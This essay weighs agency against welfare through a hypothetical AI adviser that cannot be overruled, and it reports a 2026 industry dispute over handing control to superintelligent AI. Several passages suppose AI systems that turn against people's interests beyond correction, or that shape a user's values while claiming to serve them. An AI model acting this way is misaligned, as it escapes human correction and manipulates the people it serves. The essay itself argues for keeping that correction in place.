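The price people put on control doesn't determine whether they would be right to sell it. Suppose an AI adviser in Ostrey offers to run Maren's life. It would choose her job, her home, her diet and the people she spends time with. It has studied her for years and aims only to serve what she cares about. People like her who sign up rate their lives 9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7 for those who keep deciding for themselves. Once she signs, she can't overrule or dismiss the adviser. Assume for now that it never makes a serious mistake.

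*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) predicts that people will face roughly this choice once AI is advanced enough. They could follow a far more intelligent system and have a better life, or insist on their freedom and be much worse off.

Suppose that, on scales of 10, signing would raise Maren's welfare from 7 to 9 and cut her agency from 8 to 2. Whether the gain makes up for the loss depends on how agency and welfare combine, which philosophers have long disagreed about.

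### Agency as a means to welfare

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that, on calm reflection, we can justify the importance we give to things like freedom, truth and beauty only by what they contribute to happiness. On this view Maren should sign, because a welfare score of 9 is higher than 7. The 9 already includes any dislike she would feel at being managed.

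Welfarists can explain why most people would hesitate to hand over the choice of a partner or career. In ordinary life, nobody else knows us well enough to make it, and those who offer often want something. John Stuart Mill used a similar argument against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859), writing that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. This argument is weaker against a system that has read all of someone's messages and measured her sleep for ten years.

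Bad choices also seem to support the welfarists. A man who chose two miserable marriages and a career he hates probably takes little comfort in having chosen them himself. If reliable matchmakers had offered to help him at 25, it is hard to see what he would have gained by refusing.

A problem arises if the adviser can change what Maren wants. Suppose it could raise her score from 9 to 9.5 with a drug that removed her wish to decide anything. A strict welfarist would have to recommend the drug. Welfarists could avoid this by counting deciding for oneself as part of a good life, but then health, income and satisfaction would no longer measure all of a person's welfare, and the disagreement about agency would become one about how to define welfare.

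### Agency as one good among several

Other philosophers hold that agency has some value of its own, which other goods can outweigh. This fits Sen's refusal to reduce either agency or well-being to the other. Thomas Hurka argues for this view in "Why Value Autonomy?" (1987). He understands agency as having intended effects on the world. A woman who picks one of ten careers takes up that career and knowingly rules out the other nine, so she shapes more of what happens than a woman who does the same job equally well but had no other career open to her.

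This explains why losing every option except the best one could be a real loss, even though it isn't one under standard consumer theory. It also has the usual problem with counting, since ruling out thousands of nearly identical menus changes very little.

The simplest way to write down the exchange between the two goods is

$$V = W + \lambda A$$

where $W$ is welfare, $A$ is agency and $\lambda$ is how many points of welfare one point of agency is worth. Maren should sign if $9 + 2\lambda$ is more than $7 + 8\lambda$, which means that $\lambda$ must be below one third. The control premiums from experiments can't supply $\lambda$, since they come from single choices over small sums.

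Pluralists can think Maren should sign and still believe she has lost something the extra welfare doesn't replace. Similarly, a pianist is right to let a surgeon amputate her hand to save her life, but surviving doesn't replace her ability to play. So welfare can outweigh lost agency without making up for it in the fuller sense, and anyone who accepts this has a reason to keep recording the loss.

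With a fixed $\lambda$, however, the formula always allows a large enough gain in welfare to make up for the loss of someone's last remaining agency. Philosophers who give agency priority over welfare, or who require at least a minimum of agency, reject this.

### Priority and minimum levels

Mill's defence of individuality goes beyond the claim that people know themselves best. He asks readers to imagine machines in human form building houses, growing corn and even saying prayers, and thinks exchanging people for them would be a considerable loss. He says our faculties "are exercised only in making a choice". He grants that someone might be guided along a good path without using them, but asks what would be "his comparative worth as a human being". He would presumably tell Maren to choose her own plan of life, even if the adviser's is better in itself.

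Mill was a utilitarian, but he called individuality one of the elements of well-being. He probably wouldn't accept that Maren's life with the adviser deserves a 9, even if she gave it that score in a survey. His claim about faculties is the weak point. If Maren can keep her judgement sharp by playing chess or running a theatre group, it is less clear why she also has to choose her own pension.

John Rawls gave the best-known argument for strict priority in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that a society may not trade basic liberties, such as free speech and the right to vote, for economic gains. Of two societies, the one with the better scheme of equal liberties ranks higher, and the economic comparison counts only if their liberties are equal. The rule would be absurd if it covered every small freedom, because even a large improvement in medical care could not then justify a parking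 restriction. Rawls avoids this problem by protecting only a short list of liberties, and only once a society is well off enough for people to use them.

An automated society would easily meet the second condition. Rawls also argued that the richer people become, the less additional wealth matters to them compared with liberty. If he is right, Ostrey has less reason than a poor town to sell its council's power.

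H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher, objected in 1973 that reasonable people might accept authoritarian government for a while if it made them much richer. In reply, Rawls assumed that citizens care above all about being able to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. Readers who don't see themselves that way have little reason to accept the priority he gives to liberty. But the ability to revise matters in Maren's case, because after signing she could still come to think that her life should be about something else, yet be unable to do anything about it.

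Rawls's rule covers what institutions may do to people, so it forbids the town from signing on everyone's behalf but doesn't stop Maren from taking advice.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), sets a minimum for autonomy rather than a strict order of priority. An autonomous person needs certain mental abilities, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. Raz gives the example of a man who falls into a pit where he has enough food to survive but can decide only such things as when to eat and sleep. The man makes choices all day but isn't autonomous. Residents who can adjust their lighting in a million ways but can't move house are more comfortable, but they also lack an adequate range of options. Raz adds that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something worthwhile, so options to do harm or waste one's life don't help to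 meet the minimum.

Raz's account of when to follow an authority may be the most useful part of his work for the adviser case. He thought a person has good reason to follow an authority if she would then act better on the reasons that already apply to her than if she relied on her own judgement. He excluded matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Deciding correctly seems more important for the dose of a heart drug, and deciding for oneself seems more important for the choice of a husband. Raz doesn't give a method for sorting the cases in between, such as whether to retrain at 50. A minimum level of agency can also be arbitrary at the edge. If the minimum is 4 out of 10, it may be permissible to trade a fall from 8 to 4.1 for more welfare, but not a further fall to 3.9.

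### Valdman's case for outsourcing

In "Outsourcing Self-Government" (2010), Mikhail Valdman rejects the assumption, shared by pluralists and defenders of priority, that governing oneself has value of its own. On a view like his, what matters is that a person's life follows her own deepest commitments, and somebody else may be better at arranging that.

The case for this view starts from the fact that people already let surgeons, lawyers and fund managers make decisions for them, and few feel diminished by it. If handing over each of these decisions does no harm in itself, defenders of self-government must explain why handing over the rest would. Distrust, expense and the risk of manipulation explain why people refuse in practice, but the adviser here is assumed to be trustworthy.

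One reply is that commitments change, and people often find out what they care about by choosing badly and living with the result. The Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* makes a version of this argument, describing a good life as a continuing practice of self-authorship. It holds that people remain undeveloped if they are handed even perfect results without doing the work of reaching them. A defender of outsourcing could answer that the adviser would foresee this and arrange for Maren to make some instructive mistakes. That answer seems fair for skills but odd for values, because an adviser that decides which experiences will form her values is shaping those values as well as serving them.

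The philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, discussed in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020), raises a related problem. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and is proud to serve him. Nobody forces her, so some philosophers count her as autonomous, while others see a defect in her autonomy because she tends not to form interests and ideals of her own. The adviser is supposed to follow Maren's commitments, but if she became like this wife, the only commitments she had left after 20 years might be those the adviser had given her.

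The value of some goods also depends on who chooses them. Maren's husband might be sorry to learn that she married him because a service recommended it, even if it had matched them well. An apology or a promise means much less if somebody else decides on it. This reply is convincing but narrow, because it doesn't apply to goods such as a pension fund, where few people mind who makes the choice.

*Autonomy and Orthonomy* raises a different challenge, about what counts as self-rule. It contrasts autonomy with "orthonomy", or right rule, and argues that governing oneself always depends on a capacity to govern well. On that account, a person who chooses freely but foolishly isn't a model of autonomy. She could learn to choose better, though, so it doesn't follow that she should obey someone wiser. An adviser that helped her learn would increase both her agency and her welfare.

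The most important reply is that Valdman's case doesn't distinguish making decisions from having the final say over them. Someone who hires an expert and can dismiss him at any time has delegated the decisions but kept the final say. If Maren could cancel the adviser's contract, her agency might fall from 8 to 7 rather than to 2, and most of the conflict with welfare would disappear. Valdman may well be right that the work of deciding has little value in itself, but that wouldn't show that Maren loses nothing when she can no longer say no to the adviser.

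Real advisers are also less neutral than the one in the example. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that language models' advice reflects preferences about what counts as a good outcome, which come from training and company decisions. People who take the advice as neutral may adopt these preferences without noticing. AI can also give people access to expertise and alternatives they wouldn't otherwise have, so the paper doesn't conclude that delegation is harmful.

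### Nozick's machines

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the standard thought experiment against the view that only feelings matter. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, and he expected most readers to refuse to plug in. He thought they would refuse because people want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them.

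Later surveys suggest that the refusals are weaker evidence that people value contact with reality. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard told students that they were already in such a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. When he said that their real life was in a prison, 87% chose to stay. When he said that they were really a rich artist in Monaco, the split was about even. If people mainly wanted contact with reality, far more should have left. Many seem to prefer whatever life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. Dan Weijers reported in 2014 that most people refused Nozick's original offer, but opinion was almost evenly divided when he asked about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine.

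Because of this bias, people's reluctance to sign up with the adviser is weak evidence that agency is valuable. Someone who had grown up with the adviser might be equally reluctant to leave it. Agency could still be valuable, since a biased answer can be correct.

Nozick's less famous "result machine" is closer to life in Ostrey. It produces whatever result you would have produced in the real world, so nothing is an illusion. He still found it disturbing because such machines would live "our lives for us".

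### Control as insurance

The argument so far assumes that the adviser never fails. If it can fail, even a strict welfarist has a reason to keep people in control, because someone has to notice and correct its mistakes. RAND's Boudreaux describes agency as the capacity that lets people pursue everything else they value. This is largely an argument for keeping agency as insurance, and it doesn't require agency to have value of its own.

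Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a system turns against people's interests, and that nobody can correct it once it does. The chance that this happens within 70 years is

$$1 - 0.99^{70} \approx 0.505$$

or about 50%. A risk that looks negligible in any one year becomes a coin toss over a lifetime.

Suppose people's welfare is 8 points a year if they run things themselves, 10 while the system runs things well, and 2 after it goes wrong. Over 70 years, running things themselves gives them 560 points. The table shows their average total if they hand control to the system instead. The last column assumes they can repair the system after one bad year.

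| Yearly risk | Chance of failure within 70 years | Points if nobody can correct it | Points if people can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 700 | 700 |
| 0.1% | 6.8% | 681 | 699 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 540 | 694 |
| 2% | 75.7% | 437 | 689 |

At a yearly failure risk of 1%, an uncorrectable system is worse overall than no system, even though it is better in every year that it works. The two are equal at a risk of about 0.85%. Keeping the power to correct the system is worth 154 points at a risk of 1%, but only 18 at 0.1%.

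The argument therefore has limits. If the risk is low enough, a welfarist should accept even a system that nobody can correct. People also misuse control, for instance by electing a government that breaks a working system. If human control carried its own 1% yearly risk of permanent disaster, a safer machine might be the better choice. The figures in the example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, because mistaking a 2% risk for a 0.1% risk would be a very serious error.

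To separate agency's value as insurance from its value in itself, we can ask how much of its value would remain if the system were proven reliable. A computer can check a proof that software meets its specification, but the specification may leave out something its writers' grandchildren will want. So the system would also have to follow changes in people's interests perfectly. If it did, the first row of the table would apply. A welfarist would no longer care whether anyone could correct the system, a pluralist would still subtract something for the lost agency, and Rawls would still refuse to trade away the vote.

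Researchers could survey the public about this. If 80% of people refused to hand their town's budget permanently to an ordinary system, and 30% still refused when told the system had been proven reliable, the desire for insurance against failure would account for most of the reluctance. Some of the 30% would not believe the proof, as some people refuse the experience machine because they think it might break down.

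### What is left to do when nothing needs doing

John Danaher, a philosopher of technology, is fairly optimistic that people would still have agency to use if machines were reliable and did everything well. In his earlier *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, he examined fears that handing tasks to software weakens people's minds and takes away their autonomy. He found some legitimate concerns but no decisive objection.

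His book *Automation and Utopia* (2019) argues that losing paid work would be good for people if they could live well without it, because most jobs are worse than workers tend to admit. He is much more worried about automation outside work. It could cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world, leave them unable to understand the systems around them, and turn them from agents into patients who only receive benefits. This is close to the split between agency and welfare in Ostrey.

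Danaher compares two responses. In the first, which he calls the cyborg utopia, people merge with technology to keep up with the machines. In the second, the virtual utopia, they let the machines run the economy and devote themselves to games, crafts and other pursuits with no wider purpose. He prefers the second, partly because upgrading people could preserve the competition and drudgery of working life. He draws on Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". People can still do this when machines are better at it, just as a climber who wants to reach the summit on foot can still do so when a helicopter would be faster.

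Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) distinguishes a world where nobody needs to work from one where almost no effort of any kind is necessary. In the first, people can still exercise to get fit, study to learn and put effort into raising their children. In the second, leisure also loses much of its point, because a pill keeps people fit, technology can put knowledge straight into their brains, and a machine is a better parent than they are.

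Bostrom thinks a good life would still be possible. People could have great pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake and set themselves artificial goals. Some real purposes might also survive where it matters who does something. For example, if your grandmother asked you to tend her grave yourself, having a robot do it wouldn't fulfil her request.

These activities involve real agency under the definition used for measurement, because players set goals and affect what happens. A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, or almost five bits of empowerment, but that empowerment is confined to the game. People in a town of chess players could lead exciting lives without having any say in who supplies their electricity, so a survey would need to record agency in play separately from agency over the conditions that make play possible. Danaher's virtual utopia also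 depends on someone keeping the machines running in the players' interests. His argument shows that people could have a purpose without economic power, but it gives much less reason to think they would be safe if they also lacked political power.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, the people building AI systems began arguing about this publicly. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November) that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. According to her report, they reason that once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars,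 which they say people should prefer once statistics show they are safer.

The car example is persuasive for driving but much less so for government. Passengers still choose where to go, and any of them can get out without asking the others. Nearly everyone also wants fewer accidents. There is no similar statistic for how much a town should spend on its library, because people disagree about what a good result would be.

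Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said earlier, in February, of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, which is a clear statement that agency has some value beyond welfare. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

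Anthropic's rivals took the other side without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he wanted people to have agency over the future. A month earlier, his colleague Dean Ball had attacked what he called a silent consensus in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, without agreeing that it is good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes one such AI developer, who said that permanent rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option and feared extinction more.

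That is a different argument from Valdman's. Even if the loss is inevitable, it doesn't follow that welfare makes up for it, and someone who thinks the loss is inevitable has less reason to look for ways to prevent it.

Amodei replied the same day. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared rule by AI with autocracy, which would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. In the terms used above, he puts self-government ahead of efficiency and security, much as Rawls does. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

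Amodei's main argument was that the Axios report had blurred the distinction between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting AI complete a particular task from start to finish, on which his view is mixed. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) gives his examples of such tasks as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He thinks automating such tasks is often clearly desirable and will save many lives, but that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs or to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI. According to *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, his post also said that people may want to do some things themselves even where AI does them better, to keep their understanding of important matters.

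The distinction is sound, and it resembles the one between deciding and doing, but it is hard to apply because enough completed tasks can together amount to governing. When Ostrey's income service calculates each household's payment, it completes a task and also determines how the town's wealth is shared. Whether a task counts as governing seems to depend on whether the result binds people who didn't ask for it and whether they can change the rule behind it. Providing a cancer drug that patients may refuse is clearly not governing, but using software to allocate hospital beds is, unless the town can really change the software's priorities.

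Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went beyond slogans by proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI also wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment", a goal that does not specify how the company would measure empowerment. All of these companies sell automation, so their statements are better evidence of what they think the public wants to hear than of how their products will affect people's control.

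In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely raises an objection that applies to all of them. He argues that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people, and that a truly democratic approach would be incompatible with it. He is more confident than the evidence allows that voters would refuse if asked. But keeping AI under democratic control in future doesn't give people a say in whether companies should build it now.

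### Choices that nobody can take back

Much of the disagreement about the adviser fades if Maren can leave. For a welfarist, she gains welfare and keeps the insurance. A pluralist sees only a small loss of agency, and Rawls and Raz have little to object to. Mill would still worry about her faculties. He firmly opposed giving up freedom for good, and argued that society shouldn't enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. He thought the principle of liberty can't require that a person be "free not to be free", because that one choice would give up all later use of his liberty.

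A right to leave has to be usable in practice. If Maren's old profession has disappeared, her savings are in the adviser's accounts, and she hasn't made a decision for 15 years, she may be unable to leave even though her contract still allows it. Her delegation would then be permanent, although nobody chose to make it so.

The question is harder for a town or a country, because its members don't all agree. Suppose 70% of Ostrey's voters want to hand the budget to the software permanently. They might be willing to give up their own say, but they would also be giving up their neighbours'. A large gain in average welfare compensates the other 30% only if they think it does.

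People who haven't been born yet can't agree to give up agency in exchange for welfare. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living and that no generation may bind the next. He calculated that laws and constitutions should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that later generations benefit from what earlier ones build and that constant renewal would be unstable. Most countries have followed Madison, but nearly all let later citizens amend the constitution, though often with difficulty. Later generations would not have that option if they inherited a system that no one could correct.

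Rawls's test for such choices is to ask what principles people would accept if they didn't know who they would be or which generation they would belong to. Somebody who might be born in the first or the tenth generation after a handover can't count on the early gains. A yearly risk of 0.1%, which looked tolerable over one lifetime, gives a 63% chance of failure within 1,000 years.

Later generations would probably be content because they grew up with the system, but their contentment can't show that the arrangement was fair to them if they would be equally content under almost any arrangement that kept them comfortable. If the arrangement came up for renewal every 20 years, and there was a tested way to run things without the system, they could decide for themselves whether to keep it, with very little loss of welfare.
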